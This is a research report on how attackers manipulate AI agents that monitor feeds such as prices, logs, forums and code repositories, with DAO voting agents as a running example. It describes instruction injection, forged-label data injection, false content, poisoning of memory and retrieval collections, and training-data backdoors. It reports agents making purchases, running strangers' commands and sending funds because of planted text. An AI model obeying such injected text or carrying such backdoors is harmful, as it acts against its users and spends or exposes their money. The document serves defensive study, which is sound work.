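# Manipulating AI agents through the data they monitor: false signals, spam and fake events, and the defences against them

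## Agents that act on outside signals

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that reads information, makes decisions and acts through tools, with little or no human input at each step. Some agents work only on what their owner gives them, such as a draft or a spreadsheet. Others monitor feeds, which are streams of outside information such as a token's price, a server's logs, a discussion forum or the changes to a piece of software. People other than the agent's owner can write to most feeds, so someone may be able to make the agent act wrongly by changing what it reads, without breaking into it.

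The problem occurs in computer operations, software development and finance, and takes a particularly open form in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Members of a DAO vote on proposals, usually in proportion to the tokens they hold, and programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, help carry out the organisation's rules. Most members don't vote, which is the main reason people have proposed letting agents do it.

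### From event to action

A monitoring agent starts a cycle when an event occurs, such as a new proposal, a price crossing a threshold, a server error or a timer running out. It calls tools to fetch the discussion thread, price history or log entries around the event. The model interprets this data, judging for example whether a fault is real or whether the community supports a proposal. It then chooses an action and carries it out through another tool. The result appears in the feeds the agent monitors and may start another cycle.

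*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) divides a blockchain agent's work into observing the state of the ledger, forming an intended transaction and authorising its execution. Some agents only analyse, some prepare a transaction for somebody else to approve, and some sign transactions themselves. The stakes are higher than with ordinary web services because nobody can reverse a finalised transaction, so a wrong payment is usually lost.

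False input enters when the agent gathers data, and the agent often has no independent information to check it against. If its only price feed falsely shows a crash, the agent will treat the crash as real, and even a model that reasons well will be reasoning from a false premise.

### Who can write to each feed

| Feed | Who can write to it | What an agent may do in response |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Traders, whose purchases and sales set the price; the exchanges and data firms that publish it; the operators of an oracle, a service that reports outside facts, such as prices, to a blockchain program | Buy or sell, close a loan, halt trading |
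| Telemetry: the logs, metrics and request traces that a computer system records about itself | The system, and indirectly anyone who can send it a request | Restart a service, change a setting, block a user |
| Forum and social posts | Anyone with an account, and one person may hold many | Vote, reply, report the community's mood, trade on the news |
| Repository events: bug reports, comments and proposed changes on the site that hosts a program's code | On a typical public repository, anyone with an account; only maintainers can accept a change | Sort or answer the report, run tests, edit the code |

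Even telemetry, which looks like the safest signal because a system writes its own logs, can contain text from outsiders. The system often copies into its logs whatever a visitor sent, such as the name typed in a failed login. A trader can move a price by spending money, though it may not take much in a market with few trades, and posting on a forum costs almost nothing.

Some communities screen the more consequential kinds of post. In House of Stake, the governance system of the NEAR blockchain, anyone can submit a proposal, but a committee reviews it before the vote. This kind of screening covers the proposal but not the discussion below it, and an agent may well read both.

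### DAO-AI, a voting agent tested on past proposals

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reads several feeds at once. It takes the web address of a proposal on Snapshot, a site where many DAOs vote, and returns one choice with a written justification. Capponi and colleagues ran it only on past proposals, and it never cast a vote in a real DAO.

Four tools gather its data. The first collects the proposal's title, text, options and dates, along with individual votes. The second gives the forum thread two scores between −1 and 1, one for how far the discussion supports the proposal and one for how positive its tone is. The third tracks sudden spikes in voting, the size of the lead and lopsided turnout. The fourth collects the token's price and the total value of users' deposits from three days before the vote to three days after it, although a live voter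 could not see the later days. The model receives this data and an instruction to choose whatever will most help the organisation's long-term growth, treating the running tally as one data point among others.

Outsiders supply the input at each of these points. A proposal's author writes its text, forum members write the thread, token holders produce the voting pattern and traders produce the price. An entire thread may be reduced to two scores before the model decides, and those scores don't show who wrote the posts.

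The test covered 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap, Lido and Arbitrum. The agent's choice matched the final outcome in 92.5% of cases, while human voters who had taken part at least five times matched it 76.6% of the time on average. When Capponi and colleagues weighted agreement by voting power, the lead nearly disappeared, with the agent averaging 91.2% and the humans 90.8%. Most of the votes were also easy to predict, since the winning option had 94% of the voting power on average.

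Results differed for contested proposals, which Capponi and colleagues defined as those where the winning option had at most 60% of the voting power behind it. The agent matched the outcome in 54.2% of these 156 proposals (58.1% of simple for-or-against ballots and 42.1% of ballots with more options). Agreement with the voters is also a weak test of judgement. For most kinds of proposal, the token's price rose after roughly half of the decisions the agent endorsed, and after a similar share of the decisions the DAOs actually made.

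Capponi and colleagues had the agent choose twice, once when the vote opened, without the discussion or the tally, and once at the end with both. Only 134 choices changed, about 4%, and agreement with the outcome rose from 91.7% to 92.5%. So on ordinary records, the live signals rarely changed this agent's choice. Hostile signals might change it more often, but the experiment planted none, and Capponi and colleagues leave adversarial tests to future work. They also used a single small model, gpt-4o-mini, which is far less capable than current models, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an agent built today would do.

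### How far voting agents have got

At least one large DAO has given AI voters real power. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain more cheaply, and its DAO votes with a token called ARB. In September 2024 the DAO lent the votes of 7 million ARB from its treasury, for one year, to a project called Event Horizon, which ran a public pool where small holders could vote with far more weight than their own tokens gave them. The plan was to bring in human voters, and the team expected a few thousand, but the pool drew 10 to 15 per proposal in its first six months, according to Event Horizon's *The mission*, a progress report on the DAO's forum.

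The team then let members set up an agent by answering a few questions about their preferences, and the number of agents rose from about 10 to 150 in two weeks. At first the agents worked from those preferences and the text of the proposal. The team soon added the forum threads so that agents would consider objections as well as the proposal's own arguments when voting, and Event Horizon later connected several news feeds. These additions gave the agents better information but also let more strangers put text in front of them.

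Event Horizon's *Roadmap* reports more than 200 active agents. Each agent has one vote, and the pool casts all its votes with the majority. If 200 agents took part, 101 of them could direct all 7 million ARB in the pool. The pool had already suffered a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent participants, because its identity check was too lax. The team responded by monitoring internet addresses and shutting down suspicious clusters of accounts. It also offered to have the pool abstain from close votes that it was likely to decide.

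In May 2025 L2BEAT, a research group that also votes in the DAO, asked members to reconsider the delegation. It had made the pool the 19th biggest delegate almost by itself, and the pool had since moved to AI voting, which the DAO had never approved. Members could leave the delegation alone, cut it to 100,000 ARB or end it. They voted for the cut, and a notice in the forum thread, *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, records the start of a transfer of 6.9 million ARB back to the treasury. Event Horizon supported the change. Most delegates who explained their votes there cited the unapproved change of purpose, but L2BEAT also made the security argument that a pool with 100,000 ARB would no longer be an attractive target for capture.

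Accounts of this episode differ, and the forum is the better record. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, an overview of failed projects, reports that more than 200 agents handled over $204 million in votes until the mandate expired without renewal. But an October 2024 update by Event Horizon (2024) gives $204 million as the cumulative voting power that its human voters had used across several DAOs, $56.8 million of it in Arbitrum. That December, the team was still only exploring the idea of AI voters. In June 2025, about three months before the year was up, the DAO decided to take back nearly 99% of the borrowed votes. The pool continued after that. Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025), a poll on council elections that closed on 3 December 2025, received 385 votes. A poll the following April on moving treasury funds, Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Transfer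 6,000 ETH and Idle Stablecoins from the Treasury* (2026), received none.

NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* set out plans for a dashboard on which AI would evaluate proposals (late 2025), an agent that would vote based on those evaluations (early 2026), and a manager agent that would admit and remove committee members (mid-2026). The evaluations might later consider community sentiment and the author's reputation, both of which depend on what other people post. The team released an early version of the dashboard, and *House of Stake Updates*, a thread of progress reports from late 2025, describes it as the first AI governance product. One person who replied to the roadmap welcomed the dashboard and urged strict limits on any voting power an agent might receive.

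The voting agent is hard to find in later documents. House of Stake's mandate for April to December 2026, which concentrates on the treasury and economic policy, does not mention it, and neither does the quarterly plan in NEAR Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap*. NEAR may not have dropped the idea, but there is no sign of a launch. Academic designs follow the same progression. *QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) proposes moving from human evaluation to AI evaluation with a human decision, and then to a DAO that agents run. The paper describes a design rather than a deployed system.

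*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose data now run to 1 September 2026, classified 855 blockchain projects that advertise AI or agents and have a traded token. Of the 750 with a usable description, 91 mentioned governance, and 44 did so in a sentence that also mentioned an agent. In 23 of those 44, the sentence meant only that the token carries voting rights; in 11, it concerned rules for governing agents; and in 10, it described agents as taking part in governance. Excluding one general-purpose blockchain, those 10 projects were worth $50 million, out of $15.46 billion for all the classified projects.

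Shen and colleagues also looked for agents that check whether a DAO has carried out what it voted for. Vendors advertise them, but no project in the sample reported one in production. The count of 10 is probably off in both directions. It relies on projects' descriptions of themselves, so some of the 10 may have no working agent, and it excludes projects without a token. Still, it fits what happened at Arbitrum and NEAR. Few agents have had real votes, so the evidence on how they behave under attack has to come largely from laboratory tests and from other fields, where agents already handle logs, trades and code.

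### The attacker, and an invented example

From here on, this report assumes an attacker whose only access to the agent is writing to one or more of its feeds. The attacker can post, trade, send requests to a server or file bug reports, and may hold many accounts and a fair amount of money. They cannot log in to the machine that runs the agent, retrain its model, edit its instructions or use its keys. They may know roughly what the agent reads, because operators often publish that, as Event Horizon did. They may write a command that the agent treats as a legitimate order, or false data that it accepts as true. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has objected to AI governance, arguing that people will try such attacks wherever money is at stake.

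Suppose that a DAO runs a lending service. Depositors put in tokens, and borrowers take loans against collateral, which the service sells if its price falls too far. The DAO uses an agent to watch for trouble when no person is awake. The agent reads the service's price feeds, the DAO's forum and the service's public code repository. Its only power is to pause withdrawals, so it cannot move anyone's money.

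Even with this narrow power, the agent can make two kinds of mistake. If it pauses withdrawals when nothing is wrong, depositors cannot reach their money and may well panic, and somebody who had bet on the token's fall would profit. If it fails to pause during a real theft, the thief gets away with the deposits. An attacker might want either mistake and can influence all three feeds: a trader can push a thinly traded price, a forum member can report a theft that never happened, and anyone with an account on the code site can report a serious flaw. Some such trades and reports will be honest. Prices do sometimes crash, and a stranger with a new account may be the first to report a real theft publicly, so the DAO cannot solve the problem by having the agent ignore strangers.

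## Commands, forged labels and false claims

An attacker who wants the lending service's agent to pause withdrawals could try three kinds of forum post, each relying on the agent to make a different mistake. The first orders the agent to pause withdrawals. The second imitates the forum's layout so that the agent mistakes part of the post for a separate notice from the DAO's security team. The third uses the attacker's own account name to report a theft that never happened.

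If the agent obeys the order, the attack is an instruction injection, in which the agent mistakes outside text for a command. If it accepts the imitation notice, the attack is an agent data injection, in which the agent mistakes attacker-written data for trusted data, such as a sender's name or a tool's result. The invented theft is false content, an untrue claim or reading that the agent believes although it contains no command or forged label. The first two attacks are forms of indirect prompt injection, in which hostile content in the material an agent reads makes it do something its user did not intend.

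Researchers studied commands first. By 2022 they had shown that a person typing into a chatbot could get it to ignore its instructions. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) that someone other than the user could attack an application by placing hostile text in material it would later retrieve. They demonstrated this technique, called indirect prompt injection, against applications already in use.

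*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) traces the weakness to how models take in text. A model receives its owner's instructions and outside material together in its context, the text it is working from, and does not reliably tell the two apart. Developers now train models to give their owner's instructions more weight than other text. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, this training reduces the risk but does not remove it, and most of the tests used models on their own rather than working agents.

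### A trusted sender and an untrusted body

A model that never confused instructions with data could still confuse one piece of data with another. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an email. When an agent fetches a message, the mail service supplies some parts of the record, such as the sender's address and the message ID, while the writer controls the subject and body. An agent that should act only on Alice's messages has to rely on the sender field, since anyone can type Alice's name in the body.

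Choi and colleagues write I for the instructions, meaning the developer's standing rules and the user's request, and D = (D_T, D_U) for the data. The trusted data, D_T, is what the tool or the agent generates by its own logic: the sender field, the field names and the record of which tools the agent has called. The untrusted data, D_U, is what an attacker can control directly or indirectly, such as the body. LLM(I, D) is the model's response, either a tool call or a final answer. The attacker adds text D_A to the untrusted data, making it D_U ‖ D_A.

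In an instruction injection, the model responds almost as it would if the attacker's text had been part of the instructions:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

In an agent data injection, it responds almost as it would if that text had been part of the trusted data:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The left-hand sides are identical because in both cases the attacker has only written text in the body of an email. The right-hand sides differ in how the model internally classifies that text.

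Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoices that Alice sends, and a stranger emails the agent. In an instruction injection, the body of the email contains a command to forward the user's mail, and the agent follows it instead of handling the invoices. In an agent data injection, the agent mistakes part of the body for a second email, an invoice with Alice's address in the sender field, and pays it. This error is hard to spot from the agent's behaviour because the agent is still doing the job the user gave it.

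An ordinary program would be much harder to fool in this way, since it finds the sender field by fixed rules. A language model works out the structure of a record from how the text looks, and can get it wrong even when the mail software has separated the fields correctly. Choi and colleagues assume that the tools and the mail service work properly and have not been compromised. The attacker needs to know roughly how the agent's data is laid out, and the researchers were able to learn this for every product they attacked.

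False content can work without any such confusion. The stranger could write, from their own address, that Alice has changed banks and now uses a different account. The agent may correctly identify the stranger as the sender and still send Alice's money to the new account. In the notation above, D_A stays in D_U and the model treats it as part of D_U, but wrongly relies on it as true. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that work across many requests, describes the same danger, in which an attacker can supply the account number for a payment without giving any instruction, while the agent carries out exactly the steps its user intended.

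Choi and colleagues also make this distinction. They contrast their attack with one studied by Zhang and colleagues, in which invented experience, hidden from human readers in résumés, biased AI screening. The screening model correctly treated the hidden text as part of the résumé and gave the applicant credit for the invented experience.

### How often the injections worked

Choi and colleagues compared the two forms of injection using AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's work with email, chat, files, banking and travel bookings. They ran the benchmark's 935 existing instruction injections and 108 agent data injections of their own. With GPT-5.2 as the agent's model and no added defence, 0.2% of the instruction injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of the agent data injections.

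The difference is large, but the AgentDojo attacks were older. AgentDojo dates from 2024, so model developers have had time to train against attacks like those it contains, whereas Choi and colleagues wrote theirs for this experiment. New commands written for a particular agent might succeed much more often than 0.2% of the time. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, a report from the 2026 Black Hat security conference, describes prompt-injection flaws in deployed products that could let attackers run code or steal credentials. All three companies released mitigations. The benchmark figure shows that a recent model resists a well-known set of commands, and I would be wary of concluding more from it.

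In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues tested six models outside any agent. They gave the models records such as calendar entries, emails and code comments, then asked simple questions about them, such as who wrote the first comment. Most of the records were in JSON, a common text format that pairs each value with a field name, and the rest imitated the page summaries that web agents read. An attack succeeded if the model returned the attacker's data.

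| Model | Attacks that succeeded on JSON records | Attacks that succeeded on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Without an attack, the same models answered 81 to 85% of the JSON questions and at least 97.8% of the web questions correctly, so their failures were not due to a general inability to do the tasks. Anthropic's and Google's larger models resisted attacks better than their smaller ones, especially on web pages, but OpenAI's larger model did no better than its smaller one. Greater capability may help somewhat, but none of the six models was close to being safe.

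### Demonstrations on real products

Choi and colleagues also attacked products that people use. They planted a review on a test shopping site and tested three web agents on the page: Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Each agent mistook part of the review for a harmless button and clicked a different button instead. When asked to summarise the reviews, Claude in Chrome made a purchase. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random labels that an attacker cannot predict.

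The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI each failed in two situations. In one, a developer asked the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended. The agent mistook a stranger's comment for the maintainer's and ran the stranger's command. In the other, a developer asked the agent to review a proposed change and accept it if it looked good. The agent mistook text in the change's description for the result of a check it had already run, and accepted harmful code without reading it. ChatGPT and Claude made a simpler error as email assistants, naming the wrong person when a user asked who had sent a message.

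Asking the user for permission did little to help. Claude in Chrome asked for approval without specifying which button it was about to click. The coding agents explained their proposed commands, but repeated the false belief that a maintainer had suggested them. These demonstrations show that the attack can work on real products, but they don't measure how often it succeeds.

The three large vendors acknowledged the problem, but Nanobrowser's developers had not replied when Choi and colleagues published in July 2026. FPT IS, a technology company, summarises the research and the press coverage in *Agent Data Injection*, which dates the original reports to January. The summary cites Choi as saying that the team had not heard of any released or planned fix, and adds that nobody had reported criminals using the attack.

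The shopping attack still works on newer models, at least in one product. Choi's short post about it, *Agent Data Injection*, reports that it works on Claude Opus 4.8, and FPT IS adds Claude Sonnet 5. In that July retest, the user approved a plan with nothing suspicious in it before the agent had read the page. The model recognised the trick and refused to click any further only after the order had gone through. Neither account gives a success rate or covers models released after July.

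### Commands on the live web

Laboratory attacks don't show how much hostile text agents meet in practice. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.2 billion addresses, roughly half of a public web archive from October 2025, for commands aimed at AI systems. They confirmed 12,075 commands on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They found about 3,300 more through two services that scan internet-connected machines.

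About 4,000 of these commands were meant to stop AI systems from using a page's content, and about 3,000 were meant to make automated visitors reveal themselves. About 1,500 were meant to manipulate reputations, such as by telling the model to treat a page as the authority on its subject. Others gave the model a pointless task to disrupt its work. Around 70% of all the instances were in parts of a page that a browser does not display.

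Site operators had planted 81% of the commands in the archive. Contributors of material such as job advertisements accounted for 18%, and visitors' comments for less than 2%. This is somewhat reassuring for people running agents that read only forums, but site owners are also outsiders to an agent that browses the web.

Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing such commands. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. Most of these commands evidently fail, though even a low rate can matter for an agent that reads thousands of pages a day.

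The search looked for 3,963 known phrases, so it would have missed commands in unfamiliar wording. It also could not count forged labels or false claims, which need no telltale phrase. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found more hostile commands on live sites, in hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

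### Agents that offer help unasked

A command that fits an agent's task is harder to notice than one that tells the agent to abandon it, particularly when the agent has some freedom to decide what the task requires. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with proactive agents, which decide when to offer a user help and what to suggest.

In the experiment, an agent built on GPT-5 could recommend one of three options, such as competing products or services. The provider of one option could only write text attached to its own entry. It could not change the facts in the public records or see anything about the user. The provider used this text to instruct the agent to promote the option, leaving the agent to work out from the user's notes and history why this user might want it.

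Wang and colleagues compared this text with a neutral version in three simulated environments, using six other models or model instances to play the user. Each comparison covered 144 cases. The simulated user chose the provider's option more often with this text in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. The average increases in the three environments were 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points. The option always met the user's core requirements, but in a third of the cases it was worse than the alternatives on quality and cost.

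People might be harder to persuade than models playing people, so the size of the effect may not be the same with real users. The users in this experiment also made the final choice, whereas a monitoring agent that acts alone makes the decision itself. The result also qualifies the 0.2% from AgentDojo, although the two experiments measured different things. An agent may refuse to abandon its user and still follow an outsider's directions about how to serve that user.

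This works by instruction injection, since the agent follows directions from the provider. But the recommendation that reaches the user may contain nothing false, so a filter that checks only the recommendation might find no factual errors.

### Where the categories blur

Someone could send the lending service a malformed request containing the claim that the fault will clear if the operator restores an earlier version of the software, and the service could copy that claim into its log. An agent might then restore that version because it takes the claim for an order or for the service's own diagnosis. It might also recognize that a visitor wrote the claim and find it plausible. The same words would be an instruction injection in the first case, an agent data injection in the second and false content in the third, but the operator would see the same action each time.

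Attackers can disguise commands as advice. *Mind the Web* (2025) found that agents that use websites were vulnerable to hostile instructions presented as helpful guidance for their task. However polite the wording, such text acts as a command if the agent lets it direct its actions rather than weighing it as a claim.

By Choi and colleagues' definitions, a single log line can mix trusted and untrusted data. A time stamp that the service generates is trusted, but the visitor's text copied beside it is not, even though the service wrote the whole line. A developer who marks the entire log as trusted puts the attacker's text into D_T before the model reads anything, so the error is in the label and not in the model's reading of it.

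A true but selective news item fits none of the definitions neatly. Suppose an article reports that three large depositors left the lending service this week but omits that five others joined. Each sentence is accurate, the byline is genuine and nothing tells the agent what to do, yet the agent may conclude that a run on the deposits has begun. The article is closest to false content, because the agent reads the source correctly and still ends up with a false belief. But checking each sentence would find nothing false, so the agent would have to look for what the article left out.

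The hardest case is a real price that results from a manipulative trade. A trader sells heavily in a thin market, the price drops, and the exchange reports the drop accurately. Under Choi and colleagues' definitions, the reported price is both trusted data (D_T), because the exchange generates it by its own logic, and untrusted data (D_U), because an attacker indirectly controls it. The split works well for an email, where the service fills in one field and the sender another, but less well for a number that outsiders produce together through a trustworthy system.

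The price is real in the sense that somebody did trade at it, but the agent wrongly infers that the token has lost its value. The agent could use provenance, the record of where data came from and who could have changed it, to confirm that the price came from the right exchange and arrived intact, but not to learn why the trader sold.

### Why one defence is not enough

A defence against instruction injection has to keep outside text from acting as a command. Most of the defences that Choi and colleagues tried do this, but most of them let many forged labels through. Stopping forged labels requires a boundary within the data, so that a comment cannot supply its own author's name and a description cannot supply the result of a check. For example, ordinary software can store the true author's identity and compare it with a list of permitted authors, without asking the model who wrote what.

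Neither boundary protects against the invented theft on the DAO's forum. A post can be properly separated and correctly attributed to a stranger and still be false, so the agent needs evidence from a source the stranger does not control, such as the service's actual balances. Checking the manipulated price requires different evidence, perhaps from other markets or a longer period of trading.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects to sorting threats by type of attack, because one label can cover attacks that need defences in different parts of a system. Chu's example is the label "adversarial inputs", which covers both tampering with the numbers inside a model and planting a false document in an agent's memory. This section sorts threats by the agent's mistake, which meets part of the objection because each mistake calls for a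 different remedy. But it still leaves out where the hostile text is and how long it stays there. An agent that saves the false theft report to its memory could act on it weeks later, after the forum post is gone and the attacker has stopped writing.

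## Poisoned memory, reference documents and training data

Data poisoning means corrupting stored material so that an agent's later decisions go wrong. The material may be the agent's memory, a collection of documents that it searches, or the data that developers use to train its model. For example, a single post containing a false theft report may be enough to keep misleading an agent that saves the report, whereas an attacker would have to fool an agent that doesn't save it again each time.

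| Where the false text is | Who can put it there | When the harm appears | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current input: the text the model is working from | Anyone who can write to a feed the agent is reading | During the same task | Starting again without the text |
| Agent memory: notes, summaries and conversations that the agent keeps between sessions | The agent, which may copy in what outsiders wrote; anyone who breaks into the database | In any later session that calls up the entry | Finding and deleting the entry and any notes the agent derived from it |
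| Searchable document collection | Anyone who can edit or publish the pages it gathers; insiders | Whenever a search returns the document, for every agent that uses the collection | Deleting the document from the collection and its search index |
| Model weights: the numbers that training sets | Anyone who can get text into the training data, for example by publishing it on the web | After training, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears | Retraining without the text or going back to an earlier model; further training on clean data may only weaken the effect |

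An attacker who can only write to a feed may still reach all four places. An agent may copy a forum post into its memory, a search service may add it to a document collection, and a developer may later train a model on it. Deleting the original post does not remove these copies.

Chu's April 2026 survey also classifies attacks by how long they last, from a single model call to the lifetime of the weights. It found no benchmark for attacks that last beyond one session, but researchers have since published at least two for agent memory.

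### Planted reference documents

An agent can't keep every manual and past report in its context, so it often looks up a few when it needs them. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program called a retriever turns the question Q and each document T into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, f(Q) and f(T). It then scores each document by how similar the two lists are:

score(T) = Sim(f(Q), f(T))

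The retriever passes the k highest-scoring documents to the model, which uses them to write its answer. The score measures only relevance, so a false document on the right subject can score as well as an accurate one.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested how few false documents an attacker would need. For each of three collections, containing 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, they chose 100 factual questions, picked a wrong answer to each, and planted five false texts per question. Even when the attacker had no access to the retriever, the system gave the attacker's answer to 88–99% of the questions, depending on the collection and model.

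The set-up favoured the attacker because the retriever passed on five documents and there were five planted ones, enough to fill every place. When Zou and colleagues had it fetch 50 documents from one collection, so that only about a tenth were false, the success rate fell to 41%, which is still high given how few of the documents were false. An agent that could search for itself gave the attacker's answer 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three sets of questions.

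The models were GPT-4, PaLM 2 and others of that period, so these figures are now mostly of historical interest. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested newer models, and its poisoned documents succeeded 46.7% of the time with GPT-5.3, 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% with Llama 4. Each model faced only 15 scenarios, so the results for GPT-5.3 and Claude differ by just two cases.

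Whether a model believes a false document seems to depend heavily on what it can check. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) gave security agents a single false write-up about a software flaw. In a test on 11 real flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three well-known older ones. It accepted the claims about seven recent flaws, all of which concerned how software behaves while running, which the agent couldn't see from the material it had. It used specific knowledge of the Redis database to reject the remaining claim, which an earlier Claude model had accepted.

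Park and colleagues sort claims into three levels. The agent can check some claims against material in front of it, such as source code. It can judge others from what the model already knows, and this group grows as models improve. It has no basis for disputing the rest, however well it reasons. The results split very cleanly by level, but Park and colleagues assigned the levels partly by looking at which claims the models had accepted, so the split supports the theory less than it appears to. Still, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each accepted the false claim in all nine practice challenges they faced without a competing document.

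In five cases where the agent could consult source code, telling it to separate verifiable claims from unverifiable ones cut acceptance from 100% to roughly zero. Our lending agent can similarly check a reported theft against the service's balances. It would be less able to judge a report that a newly discovered flaw in an outside program puts the deposits at risk.

### False memories in blockchain agents

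ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) puts the assets managed by ElizaOS bots at more than $25 million. An ElizaOS agent kept its conversations with all users on all platforms in one database and consulted them when deciding what to do.

Patlan and colleagues first asked for money in a reply on X, and the agent sent them a small amount of real cryptocurrency. Marking outside text as untrusted data stopped this attack. The researchers then used a message on Discord, a chat platform, to leave a false record in the agent's memory. When a different user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent test currency to the attacker's address. The user's request was honest, and the user had no way of seeing the Discord message.

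This resembles the agent data injections of the previous section, since the agent treated a stranger's text as its own history. The record also contained instructions, so it was partly an instruction injection too. Marking new messages as untrusted does little good once the agent has saved one in its own records.

Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark of simulated blockchain work, including transfers, trades and DAO votes. Its main part has 135 tasks and 564 attacks, some of which try to change how the agent votes. They tested four models, from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Sonnet 3.7, and put much the same hostile text either in outside data or in the agent's memory. Against the strongest model, attacks through outside data almost never worked, while attacks through memory worked 55.1% of the time.

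Requiring the agent to ask for confirmation before suspicious or financial actions helped much less against false memories than against hostile outside data. This defence worked least well in the part of the benchmark that included DAO votes. That part also had the most manipulative wording, so the result doesn't show that voting agents are easier to fool than trading agents.

The researchers had more success with fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on blockchain tasks that included planted memories. Of 121 attacks against simple one-step tasks, the share that succeeded fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model still did its ordinary work. Since it had trained on attacks of the same general kind, it might do worse against unfamiliar ones.

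The benchmark inserted the false memories directly, so it measures what an agent does with a false memory but not how often an outsider could create one. The Discord demonstration shows only that an outsider can create one.

### What 250 documents can do to a model

Training data is harder to reach than memory, but the effects of poisoning it may last as long as the model does. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presents evidence against this assumption. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters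 (the adjustable numbers in a model).

Researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The model wrote normally until its input contained a certain phrase, then produced gibberish. 100 poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

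Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the total. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

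Producing gibberish after a fixed phrase is about as simple as a planted behaviour can be. Voting for an attacker's proposals is more complex, because the model would have to recognise the right proposals under many descriptions and give plausible reasons for supporting them. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more documents, and they name malicious actions by agents as a subject for future work. Their result therefore does not show that 250 forum posts could teach a model to vote this way.

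The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that make a model helpful and safe, and earlier studies have produced conflicting results on this. Its experiments put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, whereas an outsider would need a developer to collect the documents and fail to filter them out. The study makes poisoning large models look more practical, but it provides little evidence about corrupting an agent's judgement.

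### When a live feed becomes a poisoning channel

These results suggest a simple rule, that any live feed becomes a poisoning channel once an agent stores or learns from it. For memory, the rule depends on three things happening after the agent reads the false text. It has to save the false claim, call it up during a later task and then act on it:

P(wrong action) = P(saved) × P(called up, if saved) × P(acted on, if called up)

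A high success rate for one step can therefore overstate the danger. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a rate measured only after storage does not describe the whole attack. The 55.1% from the blockchain benchmark is one such rate.

The best evidence on all three steps comes from *When Agents Remember Too Much* by Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026). They gave simulated office assistants a memory of five working days and then sent them a misleading email or calendar invite. One email, for example, gave a new address for a colleague. The experiment combined 16 scenarios with five memory designs and four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

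The agents saved the false material about 98% of the time, which is unsurprising because most of the designs save nearly everything. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and got false material into memory in 50.46% of attempts. They describe four ways an agent comes to save something. Somebody may tell it to, it may have standing instructions to keep whatever looks relevant, it may summarise a long session to free up space, or it may turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. In three of the four, the model chooses what to keep. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise points out that a false claim an agent reads may not reach its memory, since summarising or filtering may remove it.

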